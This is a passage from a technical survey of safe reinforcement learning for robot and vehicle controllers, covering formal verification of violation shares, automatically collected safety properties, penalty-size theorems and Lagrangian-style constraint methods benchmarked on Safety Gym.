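- the other ten laser readings: 0 to 1
- distance and direction of the target: −1 to 1
- forbidden action: forward

The readings are scaled so that 1 is the largest value. The limit is 0.05 because Marchesini and colleagues measured this as the distance the robot needs to turn away from an obstacle at full speed. All the other intervals cover the whole range, so the property applies wherever the target is and whatever lies to the sides.

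The violation share is the fraction of this region in which the network would choose the forbidden action. If the network would go forward in a quarter of the region, the share is 25%. Eliyahu and colleagues' requirements for Aurora had a similar form, but their verifier returned only a yes or a no. Because the violation share is a fraction, it can improve gradually during training, as Canopy's compliance score can.

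The share includes states that the robot never visits, many of which it couldn't visit. Since ten of the laser readings can take any value independently, most points in the region combine long and short distances in ways that don't resemble a real room. A network could therefore have a high share but rarely collide, or have a low share but choose badly in the few situations that real walls produce.

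### Computing the share exactly

Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a program called ProVe in 2021 that computes the share with interval arithmetic. The network gives each action a score and chooses the action with the highest one. ProVe takes the interval for each input, passes the intervals through the network layer by layer, and obtains a lower and an upper bound on every score. There are three possible results:

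- If the lower bound for "forward" is above the upper bounds of all other actions, the network always goes forward, and the whole region violates the property.
- If the upper bound for "forward" is below the lower bound of some other action, the network never goes forward, and the whole region is safe.
- If the bounds overlap, the result is undecided. ProVe then splits the region and repeats the calculation on each piece.

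Suppose a region splits into four equal pieces, of which two violate the property, one is safe and one is undecided. The share of the region that violates the property is then between 50% and 75%, and splitting the undecided piece narrows the range. ProVe stops at a chosen resolution, such as the precision of the laser. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of rounds of splitting, so the process takes time, even though a graphics processor can handle many pieces at once.

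Corsi and colleagues tested whether the violation share predicts accidents by comparing six networks that give steering advice to aircraft, all of which earned the maximum reward. The researchers measured the share on only two properties, which forbid a turn towards a nearby aircraft on the left or right. They estimated collisions from a separate set of dangerous encounters. As the violation share fell from about 50% to about 5%, the estimated collision rate fell from 14.21% to 0.72%. A network that satisfied all 15 properties commonly used for this system had a rate of 0.56%.

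They also tracked the violation share while a Turtlebot3 learned to navigate. It was low early in training, when the robot mostly stayed still or circled one spot. Late in training, safety tended to get worse as the robot learned shorter, riskier paths. Networks with the same success rate had considerably different violation shares.

Corsi and colleagues overstate what the share shows when they call it an upper bound on the probability of failure. In their example, a simulated pole-balancing task, the controller rarely encountered the violating states. But a robot that approaches every wall through the 1% of the region where it chooses badly will hit every wall.

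A list of the violating pieces can also serve as a safety filter, which looks up the current state before each action. For a robot arm with a low violation share, the search took less than 0.01 seconds, fast enough for each movement, but with a share of about 12% it took around a second, which was too slow. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) say that such filters generally require significant computation at run time.

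### Estimating the share by sampling

On the Turtlebot3 properties, ProVe took an average of 157 seconds per calculation. A million such calculations during training would take about five years. Marchesini and colleagues therefore estimate the share from random samples:

1. Find the properties whose regions contain the robot's current state. If there are none, there is no penalty.
2. Draw a fixed number of random points from each of these regions.
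3. Run the network on all the points.
4. Count the points at which the network would choose the forbidden action.
5. Divide the count by the total number of points.

With 10,000 points, the estimate took about 0.06 seconds to compute. Averaged over ten partly trained networks and three properties, it was 76.17%, compared with 76.53% from ProVe, a relative error of 0.47%. With only 100 points, the error was 0.69%.

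These are errors in an average, in which individual errors partly cancel out. When the true share is about 76%, a single estimate from 100 points typically misses by around 4 percentage points. In a 2026 doctoral thesis, Marzari, in *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, derives a number of points that guarantees a given accuracy:

m = (3/ε²) · ln(2/δ)

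Here m is the number of points, ε is the largest acceptable error and δ is the probability of exceeding it. An error of at most 5 percentage points with 99% confidence requires about 6,360 points. This is conservative, since Hoeffding's inequality, a standard alternative, requires only about 1,060. An error of 5 percentage points does little harm in a training penalty, but it's too large for certifying a finished controller whose true share might be 1%.

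### How the penalty enters training

At each step, the program subtracts the estimated share from the reward. This penalty depends on the robot's position and the current network, but not on the action the robot takes at that step. Turning away ends the penalty only afterwards, by taking the robot out of the region. The robot can therefore reduce its total penalty either by staying away from obstacles or by learning to choose well near them.

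When Marchesini and colleagues used only the three hand-written properties, an unsafe state fell inside fewer than one of them on average, so some collisions brought no penalty. The program therefore creates a new property after each collision. Its region is a box of fixed size around the state in which the collision happened, and its forbidden action is the one the robot had just taken. The hand-written properties are still useful because an automatic one forbids only a single action, while in a tight corner two or three may be dangerous.

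### Results in an unfamiliar environment

Marchesini and colleagues trained controllers in four ways, with ten runs each: PPO alone, PPO with a penalty for each collision, PPO with the violation penalty, and Lagrangian PPO, which adjusts the weight on collisions to meet a limit. They then tested the best network from each run in a larger arena with fixed and moving obstacles of different shapes.

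| Training method | Goals reached | Collision cost | Violation share (%) | Cost removed | Goals lost | Cost per goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 10.0 | 52.0 | 63.7 | – | – | 5.2 |
| Collision penalty | 6.4 | 25.5 | 29.2 | 51% | 36% | 4.0 |
| Violation penalty | 7.7 | 17.9 | 18.8 | 66% | 23% | 2.3 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 2.5 | 18.2 | 19.5 | 65% | 75% | 7.3 |

The violation penalty did better than the collision penalty on both safety and task performance. Their costs differ by nearly three standard errors, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Cost also varied less between runs with the violation penalty, with a standard deviation of 1.2 compared with 8.3 for the collision penalty.

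Lagrangian PPO had almost the same cost as the controller with the violation penalty but reached a third as many goals. Its cost per goal was higher than that of the controller with no penalty at all, so much of its apparent safety came from reaching fewer goals.

PPO alone is a weak baseline because its reward gave the robot no reason to avoid obstacles. The collision penalty is a more informative baseline, and the violation penalty reduced the cost by 30% relative to it. This reduction may be partly due to the size of the violation penalty, as well as the information in it. The violation penalty applies both near obstacles and on contact, so the robot can lose points more often. The main comparison uses one weight per method, and a heavier collision penalty might have narrowed the difference.

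The Lagrangian method also had only one setting. Marchesini and colleagues set its cost limit to the average cost of the controller with the collision penalty. This is reasonable for comparing the two methods, but it does not show how many goals the Lagrangian method would reach under a looser limit. Spoor and colleagues' advice to test several limits applies here.

### What the formal check adds

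After training, Marchesini and colleagues used formal verification to compute each network's exact violation share on the three hand-written properties. They give no unit for the results, so the ratios between them are more informative than the values.

| Sum over three properties | PPO alone | Collision penalty | Violation penalty | Lagrangian PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with fixed obstacles | 1.24 | 1.21 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
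| Trained with moving obstacles | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

With moving obstacles, the violation penalty gave a sum 69% lower than PPO alone and 30% lower than the collision penalty. With fixed obstacles, the reductions were only 10% and 8%, well within the spread between runs. Lagrangian PPO also did better than the violation penalty in both settings on the rule against driving forward into an obstacle, scoring 0.08 against 0.22 with moving obstacles.

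This check is exact, but it isn't independent evidence of safety, because the violation penalty trained the networks on the same properties.

### When the rules miss the danger

Another experiment with the same robot shows that a good score on the properties can be misleading. In *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli (2023) gave the robot 21 laser readings covering all directions. They compared a penalty based on hand-written properties with one based on properties collected automatically during training, a method they call CROP.

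When the robot collides, CROP takes the state just before the collision, builds a small interval below each input value, and forbids the action that led to the collision within those intervals. The intervals and the forbidden action together form a property. If an existing property describes a similar collision with the same action, CROP merges the two by taking the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit for each input. For example, front readings of 0.02–0.04 and 0.04–0.06 become 0.02–0.06. CROP keeps properties separate if a reading is in the danger zone in one of them and differs by more than 0.1 in the other, as when one obstacle is ahead and another is to the side. The merged property can include states far from both collisions, so the penalty may sometimes discourage a harmless action.

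These are the results in an unfamiliar environment, again over ten runs:

| Training method | Goals reached | Collision cost |
|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| Hand-written properties | 8.2 | 84.9 |
| CROP | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 4.0 | 2.1 |

The controllers trained on hand-written properties had 35 times the cost of those trained with a collision penalty. Yet formal verification on five such properties had ranked them second safest of the four groups, ahead of the collision-penalty group. Marzari and colleagues don't explain the failure in detail, but a likely cause is a gap that Marchesini and colleagues had found in hand-written properties. A collision penalty applies to every collision, while these properties produce no penalty for collisions outside their regions, so a controller can satisfy all of them and still collide.

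CROP's advantage over the plain collision penalty is small here, with a cost of 1.8 against 2.4 and standard deviations of 0.9 and 0.5. The collision penalty alone did far better than in Marchesini and colleagues' test, where its cost was 25.5. Laser readings in all directions may have helped more than any change to the penalty, but the two experiments also differ in other ways.

CROP also gives up part of the original idea. According to its published pseudocode, the program computes the violation share only after a collision, so the robot gets no penalty for merely coming close. The penalty still depends on how the network would behave in similar situations.

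Marzari and colleagues write that reducing the violation share by 5.87 percentage points corresponds to 11,740 fewer collisions. That number is 5.87% of 200,000 sampled points, so it counts hypothetical decisions by the network rather than actual robot collisions.

In *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues (2025) combine CROP with the sampled estimate. They report fewer unsafe states and better task performance than existing methods, both on standard benchmarks and on robots. Marzari's thesis, which includes this work, describes a test against 15 hand-written properties, five times as many as in the original study. CROP still reached more goals with fewer collisions, even when the hand-written set also gained a new property at each collision.

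The method needs inputs that are short lists of numbers, because nobody has a simple way to describe "all camera images with an obstacle close ahead" as a set of intervals. Randomly changing pixels produces noise rather than pictures of other dangerous places. The method also doesn't guarantee that the robot behaves safely during or after training, since the penalty only makes bad decisions less attractive. In addition, the penalty for a given state changes as the network changes, whereas the standard theory assumes that rewards depend only on states and actions. The thesis proposes addressing this by adding information to the state.

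### Constraints on wasteful manoeuvres

A Turtlebot3 can also reach its target safely but make needless turns on the way. In *Enforcing Specific Behaviours via Constrained DRL and Scenario-Based Programming*, Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues found three kinds of needless turn in controllers trained with PPO. The robot turned back and forth on the spot, made a long turn in one direction when a short turn in the other would have been enough, and turned away from a target straight ahead when the path was clear.

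They describe each habit with scenario-based programming, in which an engineer writes a separate small program for each rule. Each program tracks the robot's actions and can block some of them. For example, one counts consecutive left turns of 30° and blocks any turn that would take the total past 180°. During training, the robot can still take a blocked action, but doing so adds 1 to the cost for that rule. The rules can therefore cover sequences of actions, unlike Marchesini and colleagues' properties, which cover only a single moment.

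A Lagrangian method then keeps each cost below its own limit. In early tests, the standard version optimised mainly for lower costs at the expense of the task, much as Lagrangian PPO did in Marchesini and colleagues' experiments. Corsi and colleagues therefore rescaled the weights so that the combined weight of the costs never exceeds that of the reward.

The three habits occurred about 13, 3 and 17 times per episode without the rules, and almost disappeared when all the rules were active. With only the rule against back-and-forth turns, the robot reached its target without a collision in about 95% of episodes, up from about 87%. These results come from more than 100 runs per method, far more than in the other navigation studies.

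A fixed penalty of 0.1 per broken rule preserved task performance but left many violations, while a penalty of 1.0 removed the violations but hurt performance. The Lagrangian method matched the smaller penalty on task performance and the larger one on violations. A fixed penalty between 0.1 and 1.0 might have come closer to the Lagrangian method's results.

The Lagrangian method probably did so much better here than in Marchesini and colleagues' experiments because following the rules also helped the robot do its task. Turning back and forth wastes time, so the robot gains by avoiding it, as Aurora did when it stopped cutting its sending rate needlessly. In Marchesini and colleagues' experiments, the limit worked against the reward because driving around an obstacle takes longer than driving through a simulated one. The cap on the cost weights may also have helped.

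Corsi and colleagues also ran formal verification on 60 networks trained without the rules and 60 trained with them, all with a success rate of at least 85%.

| Rule | Without rules: violation found | With rules: violation found | With rules: proved to comply | With rules: no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No back-and-forth turns | 60 of 60 | 22 of 60 | 38 of 60 | 0 |
| No turns over 180° | 51 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 41 of 60 | 19 of 60 |
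| No turning when the way is clear | 60 of 60 | 9 of 60 | 34 of 60 | 17 of 60 |

The verifier's time limit was 36 hours per question. More than a third of the networks trained with the rules could still turn back and forth in some situation, though they hardly ever did in the simulations. Marchesini et al. and Corsi et al. also ran their controllers on a real Turtlebot3, but all the figures here come from simulation.

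### Selecting a controller by proof

Neither penalties nor constraints guarantee that a network will obey a rule, so engineers can train many networks and keep only those that pass a formal check. Marzari's thesis reports a test of this approach on a simulated robotic endoscope that steers through the colon. The network receives the brightness of 16 parts of the camera image. A very bright area usually means the wall is close and reflecting the light, so the check includes four properties that forbid steering towards such an area.

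None of the 300 networks trained with ordinary PPO satisfied all four properties, compared with three of the 300 trained with Lagrangian PPO. At a success rate of 1%, an engineer has to train about 300 networks for a 95% chance of finding at least one that passes. The proof that a network passes covers every possible input in the four regions, but not dangers that the four properties leave out.

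## Hazard avoidance in simulation: how large a penalty must be

A penalty changes a controller's behaviour only if breaking the rule loses more reward than obeying it. The penalty needed depends on how much reward the unsafe route can gain, how long an episode can last and how reliably the controller can avoid the danger. Under certain assumptions, a large enough value can be derived from theory. But an excessive penalty can stop the controller from learning its task, so many researchers adjust the penalty's weight automatically during training. In simulated hazard courses, this works reasonably well when some unsafe contact is allowed. When none was allowed, several well-known methods produced robots that did worse than a robot that never moves.

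### The test courses

Most of this evidence comes from Safety Gym and its successor. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) has three simulated robots: Point, which turns and moves on a flat surface; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot can attempt three tasks at two levels of difficulty. In Goal it moves to a target, in Button it presses a marked button, and in Push it pushes a box to a target. Running into clutter on the floor adds to the cost. The episode continues after a contact, so a robot that drives straight through a hazard still gets the reward for reaching the target.

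Ji and colleagues released Safety-Gymnasium, the maintained and extended version of Safety Gym, in 2023. It includes Circle, in which a robot drives round a circle without crossing a boundary, and velocity tasks, in which a walking or swimming robot earns reward for speed but incurs a cost when it exceeds a speed limit. Studies usually report the average return and the average total cost per episode, and some add the cost rate over all of training.

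Wagner and colleagues also report the share of episodes without a violation and a "safe reward", which is the average return when every episode with a violation counts as 0. The safe reward is useful for comparing controllers that do the task, but if a controller's returns are negative, replacing some of them with 0 improves its score.

### Brief and sustained danger

Eckel and colleagues measure prolonged unsafe behaviour with the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each batch, they find the largest share of an episode taken up by consecutive unsafe steps, then average these values over batches. They calculate EMCC separately for the first, middle and last third of training, so that a long, safe final phase doesn't obscure unsafe behaviour at the start. To focus on the worst cases, they average only a chosen fraction of the batches, those with the highest values.

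Suppose episodes last 50 steps, and the longest unsafe run is 8 steps in one batch and 3 in the next. The batch results are 8/50 = 0.16 and 3/50 = 0.06, and the EMCC is their mean, 0.11.

The result also depends on the number of episodes in a batch. Suppose one episode in ten contains an unsafe run of 25 steps and the other nine contain no unsafe steps. With batches of ten, every batch scores 0.5, so the EMCC is 0.5. With batches of one, the EMCC is 0.05, although the robot behaves identically. In Eckel and colleagues' experiments, two of the five algorithms collected ten or twenty episodes per round of training and the other three collected one. If those rounds were the batches, the measure favours the three algorithms that collected one episode per round.

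Eckel and colleagues also built a small test world, Circle2D, in which a robot has to get as close as it can to the centre of a forbidden circle. The best permitted position is in a corridor on the far side, so a robot that stays well clear of the boundary has a low EMCC but never finds that position. At the easiest level, where the robot can't enter the circle, only two of the five algorithms ever reached the corridor. At the next level, where it can, only one algorithm settled in the corridor within the cost limit. That algorithm replaces the adjustable multiplier with a barrier, a penalty that grows steeply as the cost nears the limit. At the two hardest levels, where the circle's edge has dead ends, no algorithm settled in the corridor safely.

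### A penalty that is certainly large enough

In the box world, the penalty had to exceed the 2 points lost by taking the detour, which was easy to work out because there were only two routes. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) look for a threshold that holds whatever the task rewards are. They define the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty for unsafe states that makes the best policy safe, meaning that it minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state. That probability may still be above zero, for example if the robot starts on slippery ground next to lava.

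They bound the penalty with two properties of the environment:

- The diameter D is the longest time, in expected steps, that a policy can take to end the episode, counting only policies that do eventually end it.
- The controllability C is the smallest difference that a change of policy can make to the probability of ending in an unsafe state, ignoring changes that make no difference. It is 1 if every policy leads to safety or to danger with certainty, and lower if chance plays a part.

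If ordinary rewards lie between Rmin and Rmax, the following reward for entering an unsafe state is low enough:

min{Rmin, (Rmin − Rmax) · D / C}

An unsafe policy gains the most ordinary reward over a safer one when it collects Rmax at every step for D steps before the accident, while the safer policy collects Rmin at every step for D steps. The unsafe policy's advantage is therefore at most (Rmax − Rmin) · D. Its probability of incurring the penalty is higher by at least C, so the penalty multiplied by C must exceed that advantage.

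A short chain of states illustrates the formula. Every step has a reward of −1 or 0, and no episode takes more than two steps, so Rmin = −1, Rmax = 0 and D = 2. If actions always work as intended, C = 1 and the formula gives

min{−1, (−1 − 0) · 2 / 1} = −2

An agent that walks straight into the unsafe state receives only the penalty, while the safe route loses at most 2 points. Any unsafe reward below −2 therefore makes the safe route the better choice, whereas at −1.5 the agent would score higher by having the accident.

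The less control the robot has over the outcome, the larger the penalty has to be. Suppose the safe route fails half the time, so that C = 0.5. The formula then gives a threshold of −4. With an unsafe reward of −3, walking straight in earns −3, while attempting the safe route earns as little as −2 + 0.5 × (−3) = −3.5, so the controller would walk straight in. With an unsafe reward of −5, walking straight in earns −5 and the attempt earns as little as −4.5, so the attempt is worthwhile.

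The formula gives a sufficient penalty, but a much smaller one may work. If the safe route is also the quickest, no penalty is needed. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that the smallest sufficient penalty lies between two bounds and that finding it accurately is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. The formula's penalty can also be very large. With rewards between 0 and 1, a D of 1,000 steps and a C of 0.01, it is 100,000, although an episode can earn at most about 1,000.

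The theorem assumes that future rewards count in full and that unsafe states end the episode. Because of the second assumption, it does not apply to the standard Safety Gym setting, in which the robot keeps driving after a contact. The theorem also treats all unsafe states as equally bad, so a broken vase and an injured child carry the same penalty.

### Accidents that follow the mistake

Most training algorithms discount future rewards by multiplying each one by a factor γ, such as 0.99, for every step of delay. This also shrinks a penalty that arrives long after the mistake. For example, a fast robot may become unable to avoid a wall many steps before hitting it.

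*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) derives a sufficient penalty for this case. After an accident, the controller receives a reward of −P at every step forever. If H is the longest possible delay between the point at which an accident becomes unavoidable and the accident itself, the best policy always takes safe actions when

P > (Rmax − Rmin) / γ^H − Rmax

The derivation compares the best case for a doomed robot, which collects Rmax until the accident and −P from then on, with the worst case for a safe one, which collects Rmin forever. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the required penalty grows quickly with the delay:

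| Delay H (steps) | Penalty per step must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 1.73 |
| 500 | 151 |

Increasing the delay from 100 to 500 steps raises the required penalty almost ninetyfold. Penalising the decision that makes the accident unavoidable is therefore more practical than increasing the penalty for the accident itself, which supports Marchesini and colleagues' approach of penalising risky decisions near obstacles.

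### Estimating the penalty during training

In a realistic task, nobody knows D, C or H. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of the Minmax work, sets the penalty without them. Many algorithms already train a second network to estimate the value of each state, which is the return the controller can expect from that state onward. The program records the lowest and highest of these estimates and uses the difference as the penalty for any unsafe transition. If the estimates have ranged from −5 to 10, the penalty is 15. The method works with any algorithm that estimates state values and adds no settings to tune.

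Applying the penalty can cause the rule to raise it further, because the penalty lowers the estimated values of dangerous states. In this example, the estimated value of a state that leads straight to an accident could fall to −15, which would raise the penalty to 25. The rule has no obvious upper limit on the penalty, although such increases should become rarer as the robot learns to avoid the danger.

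Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested the 2024 version on a small grid with lava next to the start. In this grid, a "slip" sometimes replaces the chosen action with a random one. When moves were reliable, the controller learned a small penalty and took the short route. As slips became more common, it learned a larger penalty and took a longer, safer route. Failures still increased because the robot starts beside the lava and can slip into it before getting away.

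They also used a version of Safety Gym's Goal task in which unsafe contact ends the episode. The base algorithm was trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a close relative of PPO that limits how much each update can change the policy. They compared the Minmax penalty with ordinary TRPO, TRPO with a Lagrangian multiplier, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), with the cost limit set to 0 for the last two. All three methods earned high returns but still failed relatively often. Their episodes were short, which suggests that the robots rushed towards the goal and often crashed. The Minmax penalty cut the failure rate sharply. Its returns were lower, but the robot still learned to complete the task.

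The conditions put the Lagrangian method at a disadvantage. When the first contact ends the episode, the cost can't exceed about 1, so a multiplier that grows in proportion to the cost grows slowly. With SafePO's typical step size of 0.035, an average cost of 1 would add only 0.035 to the multiplier per round. On ordinary Safety Gym, where an episode's cost can easily reach 50, the same settings would add well over 1. A larger step size might have narrowed the difference.

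### When the penalty is too large

According to the theorems, any penalty above the threshold makes the safe policy best, but training still has to find that policy, and a very large penalty can make it harder to find. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that larger penalties can lengthen training, and in the box world a controller trained with a weight above 145 could learn never to move.

A 2025 experiment outside safety shows how much damage a badly designed penalty can do. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting*, trained a controller with PPO to steer three simulated flying vehicles that collect data from sensors on the ground and then fly to their destinations. Each step has a reward of −1, so the controller should finish quickly. They compared three ways of treating an episode that ends with the job unfinished, with 30 runs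 for each:

| Penalty for an unfinished job | Steps to finish |
|---|---|
| One large fixed amount | 105.79 ± 33.8 |
| None | 27.84 ± 0.665 |
| Graded by how much remains undone | 18.08 ± 0.845 |

The large fixed penalty was far worse than no penalty. Runs that never finished were counted as taking the maximum number of steps, so the figure of about 106 probably includes both successful and failed runs.

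The penalties differ in form as well as size. The graded one, which Wu and colleagues call a Lagrangian penalty, is a weighted sum of the data left at the sensors and the time the vehicles still need to reach their destinations. Its weights must also be large enough that an unfinished episode scores below a finished one. But the graded penalty falls as the vehicles get closer to finishing, so the controller gets a better score for nearly finishing than for falling far short. The fixed penalty is the same in both cases. The experiment therefore supports grading a penalty by severity at least as much as it supports making it smaller.

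### Weights that adjust themselves

Most work on Safety Gym adjusts the weight during training with some form of the Lagrangian method. Reward constrained policy optimization (RCPO), which Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2018, was an early version for deep reinforcement learning. It changes the weight much more slowly than the policy, so that the policy can settle before the weight moves again. Wagner and colleagues note that the proof that RCPO converges to a policy within the limit needs extra assumptions, including that every policy at which training could get stuck already meets the limit. This is a strong assumption, because it rules out the failure that designers worry about in practice, which is training that gets stuck at an unsafe policy.

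A weight that changes slowly also responds late. The two terms that Stooke and colleagues added to the multiplier come from PID (proportional, integral and derivative) control, the standard method in industrial regulators such as thermostats. The ordinary multiplier is the integral part, because it adds up all past excesses over the limit. The proportional part responds to the current excess, and the derivative part responds to a rising cost.

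Suppose the limit is 25, the cost falls from 50 to 20 over four rounds, and both the integral and the proportional part have a factor of 0.01:

| Round | Cost | Ordinary multiplier | With proportional part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The ordinary multiplier starts low, when the cost is highest, and is near its peak in round 4, after the robot has met the limit. The robot is then needlessly cautious until the multiplier falls. With the proportional part, the penalty is twice as large in the first round and falls faster once the cost is under control. The derivative part adds nothing here because the cost never rises.

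Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, address the same delay differently. They observe that a given increase in the multiplier can have very different effects, depending on how strongly the cost responds to a small change in the network. Where the response is weak, the controller needs a strong push to get back under the limit. Where it is strong, the same push overshoots. Their method, constraint-sensitive policy optimization (CSPO), therefore adds a temporary amount to the multiplier λ whenever the cost exceeds the limit:

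effective multiplier = λ + α · (excess cost) / (sensitivity)²

The sensitivity is the length of the cost's gradient, which measures how much the cost changes with a small change in the network. The setting α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.3 and an excess of 10, a sensitivity of 1 adds 3 to the multiplier, while a sensitivity of 5 adds only 0.12. The extra amount is zero once the controller meets the limit, so it doesn't change which policies solve the original problem.

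To see whether this shortens violations, Belouadah and colleagues measure how many rounds of training pass before the average cost returns to the limit. This measure resembles EMCC but counts rounds of training instead of steps in an episode. On a simulated four-legged robot, recovery took 3.63 rounds on average where the sensitivity was low and 5.25 where it was high. On a simulated humanoid, it took 2.33 and 6.17 rounds respectively. Recovery is slower at high sensitivity because CSPO is designed to make smaller corrections where large ones would overshoot. The return stayed within about 1% of its earlier level.

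### Results with a limit of 25

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, has no adjustable penalty weight in the reward. Each update searches for the policy with the highest return among those that are close to the current policy and appear to meet the cost limit. If there is none, CPO only reduces the cost, as fast as possible, until a nearby policy appears to meet the limit. In 2019, OpenAI found that Lagrangian methods did better than CPO on Safety Gym, overturning an earlier result.

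Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with eleven other methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds. Each cell here gives return, then cost:

| Task | CSPO | PPO with ordinary multiplier | PPO with PID multiplier | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, Goal | 23.8 / 23.7 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 6.4 / 25.1 | 22.6 / 26.9 |
| Car robot, Goal | 27.1 / 24.0 | 27.7 / 26.8 | 6.2 / 24.6 | 26.7 / 27.4 |
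| Point robot, Button | 10.2 / 24.4 | 9.1 / 24.1 | 1.4 / 24.0 | 7.0 / 25.0 |
| Four-legged robot, speed limit | 3,232 / 24.5 | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,190 / 25.3 | 3,056 / 19.6 |
| Hopping robot, speed limit | 1,692 / 7.1 | 607 / 22.6 | 1,579 / 21.4 | 1,639 / 28.1 |

CSPO met the cost limit on all nine tasks and usually had the highest return among the methods that did, but its lead over the ordinary multiplier is often small. On the Goal task, the uncertainty ranges of the two returns overlap for the Point robot. For the Car robot, the ordinary multiplier had a slightly higher return, but its average cost was 1.8 above the limit, with an uncertainty of 2.0. CSPO's advantage is clearest on the hopping robot, where it had nearly three times the return at a third of the cost.

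The PID multiplier had mixed results. On the two Goal tasks, its return was less than a third of the ordinary multiplier's, with a similar cost. On another velocity task, with a two-legged running robot, its return was 2,798, compared with 1,841 for the ordinary multiplier and 2,008 for CSPO, and all three stayed within the limit. Other studies had already found PID terms unreliable, and these results suggest that the right settings differ between kinds of task.

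CSPO also needs tuning. Belouadah and colleagues used α = 0.85 for the velocity tasks and α = 0.3 for navigation. A larger α brings the cost down faster but temporarily lowers the return. They also propose setting α automatically, as the excess cost divided by the limit, up to a maximum of 1. With a limit of 25 and a cost of 30, α would be 0.2. In their tests, CSPO was comparatively insensitive to the multiplier's starting value and step size, which makes sense because the temporary correction also helps reduce the cost.

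### When the limit is zero

Wagner and colleagues set the cost limit to 0, which creates a problem for any Lagrangian method. The multiplier falls only when the cost is below the limit, and the cost cannot be negative, so the multiplier can never fall. If it starts too low, the robot is unsafe for a long time, and if it rises too high, it stays too high.

CPO has a different weakness, which Wagner and colleagues illustrate with a robot that makes two decisions in a row. The first can lead to a second state, where one action is safe and another incurs a cost. The best policy enters that state and takes the safe action. But until the robot reliably chooses the safe action, entering the state risks incurring the cost. CPO reduces cost as fast as possible, so it never makes the robot more likely to enter the second state, and the robot never gets the full reward.

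At each update, safety-biased trust region policy optimization (SB-TRPO) works out the largest cost reduction possible with a small change to the policy, requires only a fixed fraction of it, and uses the remaining freedom to improve the return. With the usual fraction of 0.75, an update that could lower the cost by 4 must lower it by at least 3. In a simplified setting with finitely many states and exact calculations, the method still provably converges to the lowest possible cost, and to the highest return available at that cost.

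They tested eleven methods at the hardest level of Safety-Gymnasium, with five seeds. "Clean" is the share of episodes without any violation.

| Method | Car robot, Circle: return / cost / clean | Point robot, Goal: return / cost / clean |
|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 / 0.28 / 99% | 2.4 / 18 / 68% |
| PPO with ordinary multiplier | 8.7 / 22 / 86% | 2.8 / 42 / 47% |
| TRPO with ordinary multiplier | 13 / 18 / 81% | 0.11 / 17 / 79% |
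| RCPO | 11 / 13 / 90% | 0.0 / 12 / 85% |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 1.3 / 27 / 91% | −2.3 / 17 / 81% |
| CPO | 0.96 / 0.98 / 99% | −1.5 / 9.3 / 86% |

The Goal task rewards progress towards the target, so a robot that never moves has a return of 0. It should also have no cost, because the obstacles don't move either. RCPO, CPO and the PID method had returns no better than this and higher costs. Their high shares of clean episodes are therefore unimpressive, since a motionless robot, which the table omits, should have only clean episodes. The figures come from the end of training, when the controller still varies its actions at random, which may explain some of the contacts.

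On Goal, SB-TRPO is the only method in the table that had a clearly positive return and avoided violations in more than half of its episodes. It still broke the rule in 32% of episodes, despite a limit of zero. On Circle it had almost no violations, though a designer who could tolerate them in a tenth of episodes might prefer RCPO's higher return. CPO did slightly better with the hopping robot, with a return of 880 and no cost, against 860 and almost no cost for SB-TRPO.

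The averages also don't show how long the violations lasted. On Circle, about 9% of the PID method's episodes had a violation, but its average cost over all episodes was 27, so the unsafe episodes averaged roughly 300. On Goal, SB-TRPO's unsafe episodes averaged about 56. Most episodes had no violations, and the rest included sustained contact, which EMCC would show.

Wagner and colleagues raised the limit to 15 for the other methods, but this didn't solve the problem because the robots used the allowance. On the easier tasks they became much less safe without earning much more, and on the harder tasks the return rose modestly. Varying SB-TRPO's fraction between 0.6 and 0.9 gave a smoother trade-off, with return exchanged for clean episodes at a nearly steady rate.

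On the harder tasks, no method came close to perfect safety, not even those that put safety first at every update. Wagner and colleagues attribute this partly to sparse cost signals and to noisy estimates from a limited number of episodes. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, identify a related obstacle. As a controller becomes safer, it produces fewer violations to learn from, so its estimate of which states are safe gets worse, which eventually makes it less safe. A larger penalty can't supply the missing examples. Wagner and colleagues recommend combining SB-TRPO with safeguards that operate while the robot is in use.

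## Driving: the crash rate that a reward function accepts

A parked car never crashes, so a reward function for driving has to make a trip worth some risk of a crash. The sizes of its rewards and penalties determine how much risk. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, calculated this risk for nine published reward functions. Under all nine, driving scored better than staying parked even at a higher crash rate per kilometre than that of drunk teenagers. Some newer controllers crash far less often in simulation, although their reward functions are hardly stricter by the same calculation. A controller that can already drive well mostly chooses between careful and careless driving, rather than between driving and staying parked, and a much smaller crash penalty can be enough to make it drive carefully.

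### How driving is scored
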